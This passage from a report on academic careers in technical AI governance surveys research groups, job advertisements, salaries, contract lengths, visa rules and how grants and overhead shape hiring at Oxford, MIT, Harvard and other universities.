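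By a rough count, five of the eight papers from 2025 listed in the Algorithmic Alignment Group's *Research* bear directly on governance. One argues that evaluators can test a model's abilities more rigorously if they can tamper with the model. That matters to lawmakers because an auditor who can only type questions into a system may miss abilities that a skilled attacker could bring out. Another sets out technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Of the other three, one examines how companies' choices affect the misuse of video deepfakes, one catalogs AI agents, and one criticizes the idea of "evidence-based AI policy."

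The MIT paper has a counterpart at Stanford, a 2025 article in *Science* in which Bommasani and 19 other scholars called for evidence-based AI policy. Bommasani suggested that governments should decide what counts as credible evidence and encourage people to produce it faster. The MIT paper, published earlier that year, warns that demanding strong evidence before any regulation can leave new risks unaddressed. Both papers support policies that generate evidence, and they differ mainly over how much a government should do while waiting for that evidence.

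Stephen Casper was an author of all five governance papers as a doctoral student and has since left for Harvard. Other members of the group also have policy interests. R. J. Yew, for instance, has written with Hadfield-Menell about copyright and about rules that would make companies disclose harms in advance. But much of the group's governance output in 2025 depended on Casper, and one of the projects he worked on, the AI Agent Index, has already continued at Cambridge.

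### Harvard

Stephen Casper's new post is the clearest example of a Harvard appointment in technical AI governance, though its title is in public policy. Harvard Kennedy School's profile, *Stephen Casper*, describes Casper as a computer scientist, an assistant professor of public policy and a faculty affiliate of Harvard's engineering school. Liron Shapira, who hosts an AI debate program, introduced Casper in June 2026 as the incoming holder of a new tenure-track position. SCAI's profile, *Stephen Casper* (2025), had listed Casper as a doctoral student who worked on technical AI governance in Hadfield-Menell's group.

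The Kennedy School has therefore given a technical researcher a tenure-track job, and neither Oxford nor Cambridge appears to have done the same in a post created for this field. Casper must still pass a tenure review, in which policy scholars will presumably have to judge technical papers.

Casper's plans are a good guide to what the job might involve. MATS's *Stephen Casper* describes projects for fellows in MATS, a program that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. The projects include making open-weight models harder to misuse, studying how companies apply safeguards in practice, and auditing laws for technical ambiguities and loopholes. For example, a law might limit training compute without saying whether later fine-tuning counts toward the limit. Casper wants fellows who can teach themselves whatever a project requires and carry it from the first idea to publication, and he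 doesn't list a particular degree among the desirable traits.

These interests differ from the focus of much AI safety research. In the interview with Shapira, Casper said he wanted to halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals. Many computer scientists who describe their work as AI safety would disagree, so an applicant may find that a governance group and an alignment group have different aims.

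Casper is also a faculty associate of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society. In May 2026 the center added to its page *Stephen Casper* a RAND publication in which he and his coauthors propose "proportional" approaches to evaluating open-weight models. The center's executive director, Alexander Pascal, worked on social media and AI policy in the Biden administration. In Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Expert*, he argues that lawmakers should concentrate on incentives, safeguards and accountability and worry less about separate rules for each category of AI system. His argument is about policy, but a technical researcher could help design those safeguards.

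The Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs at Harvard's Kennedy School has long worked on nuclear security, so it is a natural place to look for work on verifying AI agreements. Its staff have traditionally come from policy, government and the sciences.

The Kempner Institute studies natural and artificial intelligence and hires for general AI research. In 2026, its advertisement *Postdoctoral AI Researchers* offered positions in foundation models for science, computational models of the brain, and cell and protein biology, but none in governance. The first position asked for experience in training or evaluating large models. A government testing body would also value that experience, but the advertisement did not ask applicants to use it for government testing.

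### Princeton, Berkeley, Georgetown and Boston

Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy belongs to the School of Public and International Affairs but has strong links to computer science. Its members, including computer science professor Arvind Narayanan, were among the 100 experts who contributed to the first International AI Safety Report. The experts came from 33 countries and intergovernmental organizations (Ali, 2025).

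Peter Henderson, another Princeton researcher, holds a joint appointment in the computer science department and the policy school. The Knight First Amendment Institute's page *Peter Henderson* lists work on building safe AI systems and on how law and evidence-based policy can improve them. Henderson has also written about a "safe harbor" that would legally protect researchers from retaliation when they test a company's AI system in good faith. A lawyer can draft the protection, but its terms have to cover what testers do, such as trying to break through a model's safeguards.

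At Berkeley, Mulligan's School of Information houses the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, which publishes risk-management guidance for developers of general-purpose AI. Jennifer Chayes, also at Berkeley, co-led a 2025 report advising California on frontier AI, and the Berkeley computer scientists Dawn Song and Joseph Gonzalez were among the report's senior advisers.

Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology employs analysts who combine data work with policy. Two of them, neither a professor, collaborate with the MIT AI Risk Initiative. Adrian Thinnyun, a data research analyst with a master's degree in computer science, works on the center's public data platform. Mina Narayanan, a research analyst, studies AI standards, risk management and evaluations.

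Boston University's Pardee Center announced an AI Governance & Data Initiative in December 2026, which so far looks like a policy program. It opened with a panel on geopolitical competition, regulation and public trust. Pardee School of Global Studies' *Pardee Center launches AI Governance & Data Initiative* names political scientists and international relations scholars as moderators, along with a data analyst, but announces no posts. One panelist, Mehrnoosh Sameki of Microsoft, argued that because AI systems keep changing, organizations need ways to turn legal requirements into safeguards that they can apply continuously. The initiative will become relevant to technical researchers if it hires engineers to work on that technical governance problem.

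### Hybrid researchers or mixed teams?

American universities use both. The table shows how five of the researchers above came to combine technical and policy skills.

| Researcher | Technical training | Policy training or experience | Current post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Thompson | Master's degrees in computer science and statistics | Doctorate in business and public policy | Research scientist and director, MIT FutureTech |
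| Peter Henderson | Doctorate in computer science | Law degree | Assistant professor, Princeton |
| Mina Narayanan | Bachelor's degree in software engineering | Master's degree in public policy and management; worked at the State Department | Research analyst, Georgetown |
| Stephen Casper | Doctorate in computer science | Research residency at the UK AI Security Institute | Assistant professor, Harvard |
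| Rishi Bommasani | Doctorate in computer science | Helped to write California's report and the EU's code of practice | Senior research scholar, Stanford |

All five have a degree in computer science or software engineering. Thompson, Henderson and Narayanan also studied law or policy formally, while Casper and Bommasani seem to have learned it mostly by working with governments. Five people are too few to prove much, and biographies list degrees more reliably than skills, so a lawyer who taught herself to evaluate language models could be just as capable but harder to spot. Still, the table is consistent with Oxford's practice of recruiting mathematicians and training them in governance.

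The larger projects rely on teams. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025) had three leaders: Chayes from Berkeley, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li from Stanford, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a lawyer who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Bommasani and Scott Singer, who works on policy at Carnegie, were the lead writers. The advisers included Ho, Liang and the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain. Bommasani credits the report with leading to the first American laws on frontier AI. The group wanted specialists in law, computer science and international policy even with a hybrid researcher as a lead writer.

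Teams work well when the leader can divide the job. At the MIT AI Risk Initiative, a psychologist can design a procedure for classifying risks and an engineer can build the database, without either mastering the other's field. Casper's project of auditing laws is harder to divide. A lawyer may read a clause about training compute and see nothing wrong, and an engineer who could spot the loophole may never read the bill. They could find it together by going through the text line by line, but one person who understands both subjects would probably be faster and would know which clauses to worry about.

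RegLab and FutureTech are each led by someone who knows more than one field and employs specialists, so they need far fewer hybrid researchers than if they hired one for every project. The leader chooses questions that matter to governments and can tell whether the technical answer is any good. But a lot depends on the leader. If Ho or Thompson left, someone else would have to raise money and connect the specialists' work to policy. A smaller group can have the same problem when a professor leaves for a company.

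None of these centers has compared mixed teams with hybrid researchers, and their publications can't show which works better, because an author list rarely shows who noticed the crucial problem. It would help to know how often mixed teams missed something that a hybrid researcher later caught, or how often hybrid researchers made errors that a specialist would have avoided.

According to their job advertisements, two early-career positions, RegLab's research fellowship and FutureTech's postdoc, require technical skills but let people learn most of the policy after they arrive. A computer scientist with no policy experience therefore has a realistic chance of entering the field through either. A law or politics graduate would do better to apply for RegLab's policy analyst posts, or to learn enough statistics and programming to compete for the technical ones.

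## What do the posts require, pay and promise?

In autumn 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative was recruiting a postdoc and a senior postdoc in AI verification. According to the Oxford Martin School's vacancies list, they would look for ways to check whether AI data centers are following rules on computing. The methods would have to protect private information, withstand attacks and suit future international agreements. Applications closed on November 9.

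Candidates for the junior post needed doctoral-level or equivalent expertise in a technical area of AI, such as machine learning, and "ideally" practical or policy experience in a field such as technology policy or arms control. The senior post required advanced technical expertise and the ability to contribute to policy-relevant work, but not a past job in policy. An arms-control negotiator with no technical training in AI would therefore not qualify for either post. The project covers political as well as technical approaches to verification, and the Initiative presumably expects colleagues to provide much of the political expertise.

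The table below compares these two posts with nine others. This is a small sample, not a survey. Seven of the eleven posts are at Oxford, and short advertisements often omit details given in the full job description.

The University of Oxford advertised five other posts that the Initiative houses or pays for. The *Postdoctoral Researcher* (2025) would model cause and effect in AI systems and work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The *Senior Researcher in Interpretability and AI Safety* (2026) would study systems that keep learning and find out whether their safety properties remain as they change. The other three posts concerned policy: *Postdoctoral Researcher in AI & Risk* (2026), *Postdoctoral Researcher in AI & Law* (2026) and *Postdoctoral Researcher in AI & Geopolitics* (2026).

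Two posts are at MIT FutureTech. The advertisement for its postdoc in AI performance and safety is undated. It offered $65,000 to $75,000, and FutureTech said that MIT's human resources office had "unfortunately" set these salaries. The bottom of that range is below the $69,000 to which MIT raised its minimum postdoc salary in January 2025, according to MIT's *Postdoctoral Salary and Health Insurance Rates*, so FutureTech probably wrote the advertisement in late 2024, or in 2025 with an out-of-date figure. MIT FutureTech's *Senior Researcher*, also undated, advertises a post with the MIT AI Risk Initiative.

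The *Full-Time Postdoctoral Fellow* at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab researches the economics of very advanced AI. Possible topics include AI safety and the governance structures that would spread AI's benefits widely, so the job is close to technical AI governance but not part of it. This report includes the last post, at Harvard's Kempner Institute, to show what a university pays for machine-learning skill alone.

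| Post | Degree | Technical skills | Policy or management skills | Pay per year | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postdoc in AI verification, University of Oxford, November 2026 | Doctorate or equivalent expertise | Required: AI research, such as machine learning | Desirable: practical or policy experience | £40,178–£48,700 | Two years |
| Senior postdoc in AI verification, University of Oxford, November 2026 | Not named | Required: advanced AI expertise | Required: ability to contribute to policy-relevant work | £50,067–£59,396 | Two years |
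| Senior researcher in interpretability, University of Oxford, September 2026 | Doctorate in machine learning, computer science or a close field | Required: large experiments on AI models, strong publications | None mentioned | £49,119–£58,265 | One year, perhaps a second |
| Postdoc in causal modeling, University of Oxford, May 2025 | Not named | Duties include causal models, interpretability and verification | None mentioned | £38,674–£46,913 | Two years |
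| Postdoc in AI and risk, University of Oxford, March 2026 | Not named | None mentioned | Highly desirable: engagement with public policy and international institutions | £49,119–£58,265, or £39,424–£47,779 with less experience | Two years |
| Postdoc in AI and law, University of Oxford, April 2026 | Not named | None mentioned | Duties include legal research and contact with governments | £39,424–£47,779 | One year |
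| Postdoc in AI and geopolitics, University of Oxford, May 2026 | Not named | None mentioned | Duties include research on international governance and contact with policymakers | £39,424–£47,779 | Two years |
| Postdoc in AI performance and safety, FutureTech, probably late 2024 | Doctorate in computer science, AI or a related field | Wanted: deep-learning experiments and model training | None mentioned | $65,000–$75,000 | Not stated |
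| Senior researcher on AI risk, MIT FutureTech, undated | None required; doctorate preferred | None required; AI risk, governance or safety expertise preferred | Required: project management, supervision, work with outside partners | Not stated | One year, renewable if funding allows |
| Postdoc in economics of advanced AI, Stanford Digital Economy Lab, from fall 2026 | Doctorate in economics, computer science or a related field | Wanted: economic modeling, programming | None required | $85,000–$90,000 | Two years |
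| Postdoctoral AI researcher, Kempner Institute, June 2026 | Recent doctorate in a quantitative field | Required: building, training or testing AI models | None mentioned | $100,000 | One year, renewable up to three |

### Who are the posts for?

Most of the technical posts suit a machine-learning researcher with an interest in policy. For the interpretability post, the University of Oxford wanted a strong publication record in venues such as the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR or established AI safety workshops. The Kempner Institute wanted hands-on experience with standard deep-learning software and the ability to use AI coding tools such as Claude Code. It accepts substantial open-source work as well as papers, and asks shortlisted candidates for a short video about their past research.

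There is no standard way to prove policy skill. The verification advertisements don't specify whether a year at a regulator is worth more than a published report on arms control. A hiring panel can much more easily defend choosing a finalist with three more conference papers than one who has worked for a government. This probably puts hybrid researchers at a disadvantage, since they have spent some of their time on work that panels can't readily compare. This is an inference from the advertisements' wording, though, and panels may use more judgment than it suggests.

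Oxford's posts in risk, law and geopolitics suit a lawyer or political scientist. They mainly require policy knowledge, and none of the three advertisements mentions programming or machine learning. Oxford also advertised the law post to Harvard law graduates, on a page that described research on regulation, existing legal frameworks and AI's effects on the rule of law. The job still calls for some technical literacy, because someone who doesn't know what fine-tuning is will struggle to adapt a law to it. But applicants apparently don't have to prove that literacy in advance, and they can learn from the engineers who work with the Initiative.

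Candidates for these policy posts can offer academic publications and experience dealing with officials. The University of Oxford called a strong record of both "highly desirable" for the risk post. The law postdoc must also publish, contribute to funding proposals, and deal with governments and standards bodies during a one-year contract.

The senior researcher post at MIT FutureTech is in practice a research manager's job. Applicants needed at least five years' experience in applied research methods, including systematic reviews and surveys, and had to have supervised people and handled budgets. A doctorate and expertise in AI governance were helpful but not required. These requirements fit the AI Risk Initiative's work of sorting and comparing documents. The selection process includes a short test task and possibly a paid trial, which are better than an applicant's papers for judging whether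 they can run a project.

In another advertisement for the same team, MIT FutureTech sought a part-time engineer on a six-month contract to build tools that use language models in the team's research, and to work out which judgments still need human review. The advertisement listed research experience as "nice to have." Oxford hires technical researchers, preferably with some knowledge of policy, whereas the AI Risk Initiative hires people who can manage policy-relevant research and brings in an engineer when it needs one.

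Some posts combine management with technical work. MIT FutureTech's *Research Scientist 1* (2026) required a doctorate in computer science or a similar subject, experience supervising staff and managing projects, and "client-service skills." The job concerns the pace of AI progress and its economic effects, so it is only partly relevant to governance. But it shows that a research career outside the professorship can require more administrative ability than a postdoc does.

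### Cambridge's shorter and less technical posts

Cambridge's most technical post in the sample was also one of the shortest. The research assistant on the AI-agent benchmark would earn £33,002 to £35,608 a year, according to the University of Cambridge's October 2025 advertisement. Another copy of the advertisement states that applications closed in mid-November and the contract ended on September 30, 2026, which left less than eleven months of work. The project was to last two years, so the assistant joined partway through.

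Hughes Hall, a Cambridge college, offered an eighteen-month post as *Research Fellow in AI, Climate, and Society*, funded by a donation. The fellow would do independent research, with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, on the economic, social or climate effects of new AI data centers. An economist could do this research without knowing what the chips were computing, although a researcher on data-center verification might find the subject useful.

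The University of Cambridge's *Research Assistant/Associate in Ethics and Safety of Artificial Intelligence Systems* is closer to a hybrid post. The researcher would combine quantitative and qualitative methods in a project on how British local authorities can govern the AI systems they use for decisions about cities. The funding comes from a national research council through the UK's AI safety institute.

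Another University of Cambridge post, *Research Associate in AI risk and foresight (Fixed Term)*, is in a team that develops scenarios for the long-term effects of AI and recommends ways to develop it responsibly. Both advertisements are undated, so they are better evidence of the kind of work Cambridge does than of its current openings.

### Tenure-track posts

Some tenure-track posts require both technical and policy skills. UC San Diego's *Assistant, Associate, or Full Professor (Ladder Rank)* (2025) advertised for at least one professor of AI and public policy with expertise in both a technical and a policy domain. ("Ladder rank" is the University of California's term for tenured and tenure-track posts.) Applicants needed practical data science skills and teaching experience in both domains. The university based the post in its data science institute and specified that it was "not a joint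 appointment."

UC San Diego also explained how applicants could show policy skill. Senior applicants could give examples of how their work had affected society, and junior ones could describe the effects they hoped for. This is vaguer than a list of conferences, but it lets a new researcher make a case.

"AI and public policy", however, can mean either using AI to improve policy, for example by predicting which bridges need repair, or studying what policy toward AI should be. San Diego's list of policy areas includes health, housing, migration, trade, climate and defense, but not the regulation of AI. A verification researcher could perhaps apply by combining data security with defense policy, both on the list, but a researcher who audits language models for a regulator would find it harder to match the listed areas.

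Columbia University's *Assistant Professor of AI and Data Science for Public Policy* (2026) is more open to research on regulation. Columbia's School of International and Public Affairs wants deep expertise in AI or data science methods. It suggests regulatory questions raised by society's growing reliance on AI as one possible subject, and it prioritizes research that connects a technical area with a policy area. Expertise in an applied domain, such as geopolitical stability, is helpful but not required.

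Two other schools mention AI governance or regulation directly. The University of Washington's *Assistant Professor, Tenure-Track in Informatics* lists topics that include AI governance, policy, cybersecurity and how people and AI work together. Bowdoin College, a liberal arts college in Maine, wants an assistant professor of government who studies either the law and regulation of AI or the use of AI in policymaking. The job would suit a political scientist or lawyer better than an engineer and involves teaching two courses each semester.

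Oxford mainly expects a technical postdoc to produce good machine-learning research, but San Diego and Columbia would later expect policy work and teaching as well. A postdoc who hopes to move to either therefore has to build a policy record early, in a job where policy work may be optional.

### Pay scales

The salaries in the table depend much more on university rules than on how rare a candidate's skills are. At Oxford, a postdoc is normally on grade 7 and a senior researcher on grade 8. The law and geopolitics posts offered the same salary, £39,424 to £47,779. The verification postdoc, also on grade 7, paid about 2% more at each end, and the causal modeling post about 2% less. Those gaps look like annual increases in the pay scale rather than extra pay for technical skill. A lawyer and a machine-learning researcher with similar experience would therefore earn about the same at the Initiative,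 though an AI company would pay the machine-learning researcher far more.

Managers have some room to negotiate pay within a grade. Moving a verification postdoc from the bottom of grade 7 to the top would add £8,522, or 21%. To pay more than that, Oxford would normally have to offer a more senior job with more responsibility. For the risk post, Oxford was willing from the start to appoint at either grade and adjust the duties.

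MIT's minimum pay for postdocs has risen a little faster. In *Minimum salary/stipend for postdocs*, Waitz (2025), MIT's vice president for research, announced an increase from $71,000 to $73,308 for July 2026 and encouraged principal investigators to pay more where performance, competition and funding justified it.

Postdoc pay at MIT seems to have an upper limit of about $90,000. *MKI X-Ray Detector Lab Postdoctoral Associate* (2026), an advertisement for astrophysicists, lists that figure as the top of its range, as does IAIFI, a physics and AI institute based at MIT. MIT FutureTech's *Opportunities at FutureTech* shows that FutureTech has replaced its AI safety postdoc with one in "AI performance and predictability." The new postdoc should benefit from the higher minimum salary.

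Stanford also sets a minimum each year and lets faculty pay more if they do so equitably. The Kempner Institute's $100,000 is 36% above MIT's minimum and higher than MIT's apparent maximum, though both are in the same city. But Kempner's researchers have less independence than some postdocs, because they mostly contribute to large team projects. Oxford's senior verification researcher would earn less but pursue an independent research agenda. A hybrid researcher with an unusual idea might reasonably prefer the Oxford post.

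Universities set postdoc pay for people still in training, so they may pay managers more. In an undated advertisement for a head of operations, MIT FutureTech offered $97,150 to $162,640 to someone with a bachelor's degree and at least five to seven years' experience. Even the bottom of that range is above what MIT appears to pay any postdoc. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the manager needs years of experience that a new postdoc lacks, but a researcher who is good at running projects can earn considerably more at the same lab in a job that involves less research.

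Universities have more freedom to set professors' pay. San Diego's official scale for its AI and policy post starts at $107,100, but the university estimated it would pay $146,000 to $265,000. It adds "off-scale" money when competition or a candidate's experience requires it.

### Fixed terms

None of the eleven posts is permanent as advertised, chiefly because grants and gifts pay for so many of them. A one- or two-year contract is short compared with the academic hiring calendar. Columbia's application deadline, for example, was September 30, 2026, for a job that begins in July 2027. A researcher who started Oxford's one-year interpretability post in October 2026 would have missed that deadline. If Columbia ran a similar search a year later, the successful applicant would start in July 2028, nine months after the Oxford contract ended. The possible second year at Oxford would cover that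 gap, but a researcher can't count on it.

MIT FutureTech is hiring three postdocs to study AI progress and its economic effects. It offers terms of one to three years, but gives one-year terms only to people who already have a job lined up as an assistant professor, research scientist or research economist. Others get longer terms, so they have more time to find a job.

Renewal usually depends on funding as well as performance. The Kempner Institute may reappoint a researcher for up to three years in total, depending on funding, project needs, satisfactory work and mutual interest. MIT's post for a senior researcher on AI risk has similar conditions. Applicants can safely plan only on the guaranteed term, and may want to ask how much money the center has secured for the next one.

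### Visas

Immigration rules can exclude a foreign candidate who meets every academic requirement. The senior researcher post at MIT FutureTech does not require a doctorate, but MIT offers the J-1 visa, for exchange visitors, only to applicants who have one. An earlier version of the advertisement allowed remote work, so a candidate could have stayed abroad, but the job is now on-site in Massachusetts. A foreign applicant without a doctorate would therefore need another right to work in the United States.

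The J-1 visa suits a postdoc because a research scholar can normally hold it for up to five years. But some holders must return to their home country for two years before they can get certain other visas, and universities can't use the J-1 for tenure-track posts. They usually use the H-1B, a visa for skilled workers, for those posts.

The cost of an H-1B has been uncertain since September 2025, when President Trump ordered a $100,000 payment for certain new applications. In June 2026, Judge Leo Sorokin struck down the fee in a case brought by 20 states (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*, 2026). An appeals court refused to suspend that ruling in July (Raymond, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, 2026). Trump renewed the order in September, but the fee was still blocked in court, according to Anderson's *Trump Enacts New Immigration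 Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders* (2026).

The Department of Homeland Security has proposed a separate regulation with a fee of $103,265. Bureaucracy Times' *A Court Struck Down the $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026) gives September 24 as the deadline for public comments. Universities will need to check whether any final rule applies to them, since they are exempt from the annual limit on H-1B visas. If it does, the fee for hiring one assistant professor from abroad could exceed a postdoc's annual salary.

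Britain has no comparable fee, but researchers often pay more of their immigration costs themselves. Most adults who come on a work visa must pay a health surcharge in advance, which the government set at £1,035 a year in February 2024. A couple moving to Oxford for a two-year post would pay £4,140, or about a tenth of the verification postdoc's starting salary, plus visa application fees. Some universities reimburse part of the cost.

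In July 2025 the British government raised the standard minimum salary for a Skilled Worker visa to £41,700, which is more than the bottom of Oxford's grade 7. This is less of an obstacle for many postdocs and for people with a relevant doctorate, who have lower minimums. Technical researchers from some countries may also need security clearance before they can work on sensitive subjects, including AI, which can delay the start of a short contract.

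A Skilled Worker visa depends on the employer that sponsors it. When the job ends, the researcher normally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor or leave the country. The Global Talent visa is better for someone on a series of short contracts, because it can last up to five years and lets the holder change employers. To get one, most researchers need an endorsement of their work or a qualifying academic post or grant. Established scientists usually find these easier to get than people who have just finished a doctorate.

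## Who pays for the posts, and how do grant cycles shape them?

Donors pay for much of the research in technical AI governance, and one of them funded the start of Oxford's program. In March 2025 Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant to Oxford of £4,251,555 over four years. Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* gives the purpose as creating the technical program, with support for postgraduate students, postdocs and visiting faculty. Good Ventures is the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Their fortune has supplied most of the money Coefficient has given away.

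The grant is worth about £1.06 million a year, which pays for roughly 14 posts, not the 25 you would get by dividing it by a postdoc's salary. The grant's four-year limit restricts hiring as much as its size does.

### From call to renewal

A grant usually begins with a call for proposals. Under Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, applicants first wrote an expression of interest, which was supposed to take an hour, and Coefficient aimed to reply within three weeks. Those who passed this stage spent two to six hours on a full proposal, waited up to three more weeks, and settled the budget with the staff member investigating the grant. Coefficient can also move much faster. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), its head of AI grantmaking describes approving $10 million for a new institute, led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, 12 days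 after the first conversation.

Governments take longer to award grants. On July 30, 2025, Britain launched a fund for research on making AI systems act as intended (UK government, *The Alignment Project*). It announced the first awards almost seven months later, on February 20, 2026 (UK government, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*).

The university then has to accept the money. At one University of Oxford department, the grants team gets the award letter signed, negotiates a contract if the funder wants one, makes agreements with any partner institutions and sets up an account. Nobody can spend anything until the account is open. Oxford found one grant to its former Future of Humanity Institute too hard to accept. Britain's research councils may also withdraw an offer if the project isn't set up in time, according to UKRI's *Accepting your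 offer*.

A center can skip most of the recruitment process by naming people in its grant proposal. The University of Cambridge veterinary school, for example, can start employing named staff immediately, but must write a job description and a list of required skills before filling a new post. A principal investigator in a hurry therefore has a good reason to name a postdoc who already works at the center. This helps the center keep people, but makes it harder for an outsider, such as an engineer leaving a regulator, to get hired.

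Doctoral students take the longest to recruit because they apply in winter and start the following October. The University of Oxford (2026) advises researchers who start a five-year fellowship in January to advertise a doctoral project by August, for a student to begin in October of the next year, 21 months after the fellowship starts. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative took about seven months, and its first seven students started in autumn 2025. The usual deadlines had passed by March, so the initiative probably either chose from people who had already applied to Oxford or had known for some time that the money was coming.

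Researchers have to think about renewing their funding almost as soon as they arrive. Coefficient's usual first grant lasts one or two years, after which it considers a larger one, so Oxford's four years were generous. A postdoc on a one-year grant who sought new money from a fund as slow as the Alignment Project would have to apply within five months of starting to avoid a gap, before they had many results to show. Some posts depend on a renewal that the researcher has no part in. Stanford's *IRiSS Predoctoral Researcher* offers a year's work on AI governance with Rob Reich, and a second year depends partly on new funding for the whole program.

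### Overhead

Overhead is the part of a grant that pays a university's indirect costs, such as buildings, libraries and administration. Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* limits it to 10% of direct costs, so a $110 grant can include at most $10 for overhead. Open Philanthropy's *Policy on Indirect Costs* set the same limit before the Oxford award, and £4,251,555 is exactly £3,865,050 plus 10%. Schmidt Sciences, another large American funder, also sets a maximum of 10%, and OpenAI's *Indirect costs / overhead policy* did the same in earlier grant terms.

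The real indirect costs are much higher. British universities calculate them per researcher, whatever the researcher earns. In 2019 the figure for a full-time, office-based researcher at Cambridge was £65,746 a year, according to the University of Cambridge's *Briefing note*. *Research funding*, a more recent guide from Oxford Brookes University, puts it at roughly £75,000. A typical Oxford postdoc costs about £55,000 a year to employ, so the indirect costs can exceed the cost of employing the researcher.

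Research councils pay 80% of the full cost, including overhead. If a postdoc costs £55,000 a year to employ and adds £75,000 in overhead, a council would pay £104,000 a year and Coefficient £60,500. A £1 million grant would therefore fund nearly 10 years of a postdoc's work if it came from a council and more than 16 if it came from Coefficient. A center director would prefer Coefficient's terms, but the university's finance office would prefer the council's, because it would recover £49,000 of overhead per year of work from the council and only £5,500 from Coefficient.

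The British government gives universities extra money to support research that charities fund, and Research England's *2026 to 2027 grant data tables* show £37.3 million for Oxford, or about 18% of its average research income from charities. But that scheme normally counts only British charities, so Oxford probably gets no extra money for an American foundation's grant. Departments don't gain much from overhead either. Cambridge's central administration keeps 80% of the overhead it recovers from most charities and gives the department the rest. Under the same split, the £386,505 of overhead in the Oxford grant would bring the host department about £19,000 a year.

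In the United States, universities negotiate overhead rates with the federal government. Harvard's *Indirect Costs* sets a minimum overhead rate of 68.5% for most company-sponsored research. On $100,000 of direct costs, that adds $68,500, compared with $10,000 under Coefficient's rule. If a company's policy allows less than Harvard's minimum, the principal investigator has to cover the difference. A senior professor may have spare funds for this, but a new assistant professor probably won't, and may have to turn down a grant that would have paid for a postdoc.

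### What £4.25 million buys

The table below shows why the Oxford grant pays for fewer postdocs than its size suggests. It uses the university's 2025–26 employment costs for a postdoc in the middle of grade 7, who earns £42,794.

| Calculation | Postdocs the grant could support at once |
|---|---|
| Divide £1.06 million a year by the salary | 25 |
| Take out the overhead first, leaving £966,000 a year | 23 |
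| Count the employer's tax and pension contributions, which raise the cost of each postdoc to £54,882 | 18 |
| Add £10,000 per person for travel, computing and other research costs | 15 |
| Allow for annual increments and a 2% yearly pay rise | 14 |

The £10,000 is the baseline that Oxford suggests for a doctoral student, and a postdoc who trains AI models could easily spend more.

Oxford planned to spend only part of the grant on postdocs. A British doctoral student would cost about £161,000 over four years, based on the fees and stipend in the University of Oxford's *Research Studentship in Computer Engineering for AI-Driven Manufacturing*. An overseas student would cost about £235,000, because the fees are more than three times as high. Both estimates include £10,000 a year for research costs and 4% annual growth in fees and stipends, with no fees in the fourth year. On the same assumptions,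 a postdoc would cost £276,000, so an overseas student is not much cheaper. But £106,000 of the overseas student's cost is fees, which go back to the university. A finance office unhappy about 10% overhead may therefore be more willing to accept a grant that funds many studentships.

Here is a possible budget for the £3.87 million of direct costs. It is guesswork except for the numbers of students and postdocs, which match those who arrived in autumn 2025, though other funding may have covered some of them.

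| Use | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| Four British and three overseas doctoral students | £1.35 million |
| Two postdocs | £0.55 million |
| One senior researcher | £0.34 million |
| One program manager on a postdoc's salary | £0.24 million |
| Remainder | £1.39 million |

The grant could support eleven people for its full length. The rest of the money might pay for visiting faculty and computing, or for about seven more students. But those students would have to start a year later, and the grant might end before they finished.

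### The last safe start date

The public description gives the grant's length but not its start date. The four years will end in March 2029 if they began just after the award, or in September 2029 if they began when the first students started. For each case, the table shows the latest date a post could start and still be funded to its end by the grant.

| Post | Grant ends March 31, 2029 | Grant ends September 30, 2029 |
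|---|---|---|
| Two-year postdoc | April 1, 2027 | October 1, 2027 |
| Three-year doctorate | October 2025 | October 2026 |
| Four-year doctorate | None | October 2025 |

A four-year grant can cover a four-year doctorate only if the student starts on the grant's first day. The joint studentship that the AIMS CDT advertised for October 2026 lasts until September 2030, a year or more after this grant ends. Since the center described the studentship as fully funded, Oxford must have another source for the final year or be willing to pay for it if none is found.

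The two-year posts in AI verification, for which applications closed on November 9, 2026, are also close to the limit. Oxford didn't name the funder in its advertisement. If this grant pays for the posts and ends in March 2029, the postdocs must start within about 20 weeks of the closing date to complete their two years. That would be easy for someone finishing a doctorate in Oxford, but difficult for someone who needs a visa and has to give three months' notice.

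After the last safe date, a center can still hire, but only on shorter contracts. A postdoc who joined in October 2028 would have between six months and a year. The center could struggle to attract good candidates even with plenty of money left. Funders can help with a no-cost extension, which lets a university spend leftover money after the grant's end date. But Schmidt Sciences considers extensions case by case and does not guarantee them, according to *The Science of Trustworthy AI Research Agenda* (2026).

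### Who funds governance, and who funds only technical safety?

Coefficient is the most important funder for this field because its funding call listed technical AI governance as a separate subject, along with policy development, law and international governance. It closed the call in January 2026. Coefficient expects to give more to AI governance but wants its staff to spend more time finding gaps themselves, so researchers they don't already know may find it harder to get their attention.

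Coefficient's spending on technical AI safety, security and training rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and is expected to reach $1 billion or more in 2026. The largest grants it mentions go to nonprofits. Epoch AI, the research group that tracks data centers, is to receive $68 million over three years, about 17 times as much per year as Oxford's program. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might misbehave, is to receive more than $70 million over two years. Coefficient also encourages its grantees to raise salaries to compete for staff, which Oxford can do only within its pay grades. University grants can be much smaller. Open Philanthropy's *University of Oxford AI Cybersecurity Project* describes a gift of $264,666 over two years to Oxford's school of government for work on protecting advanced AI from theft.

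The Astralis Foundation also offered about $10 million in 2026, through *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, for research on what countries other than the United States and China can do about AI. The suggested roles include evaluating models and verifying agreements, so a hybrid researcher could have made a strong application.

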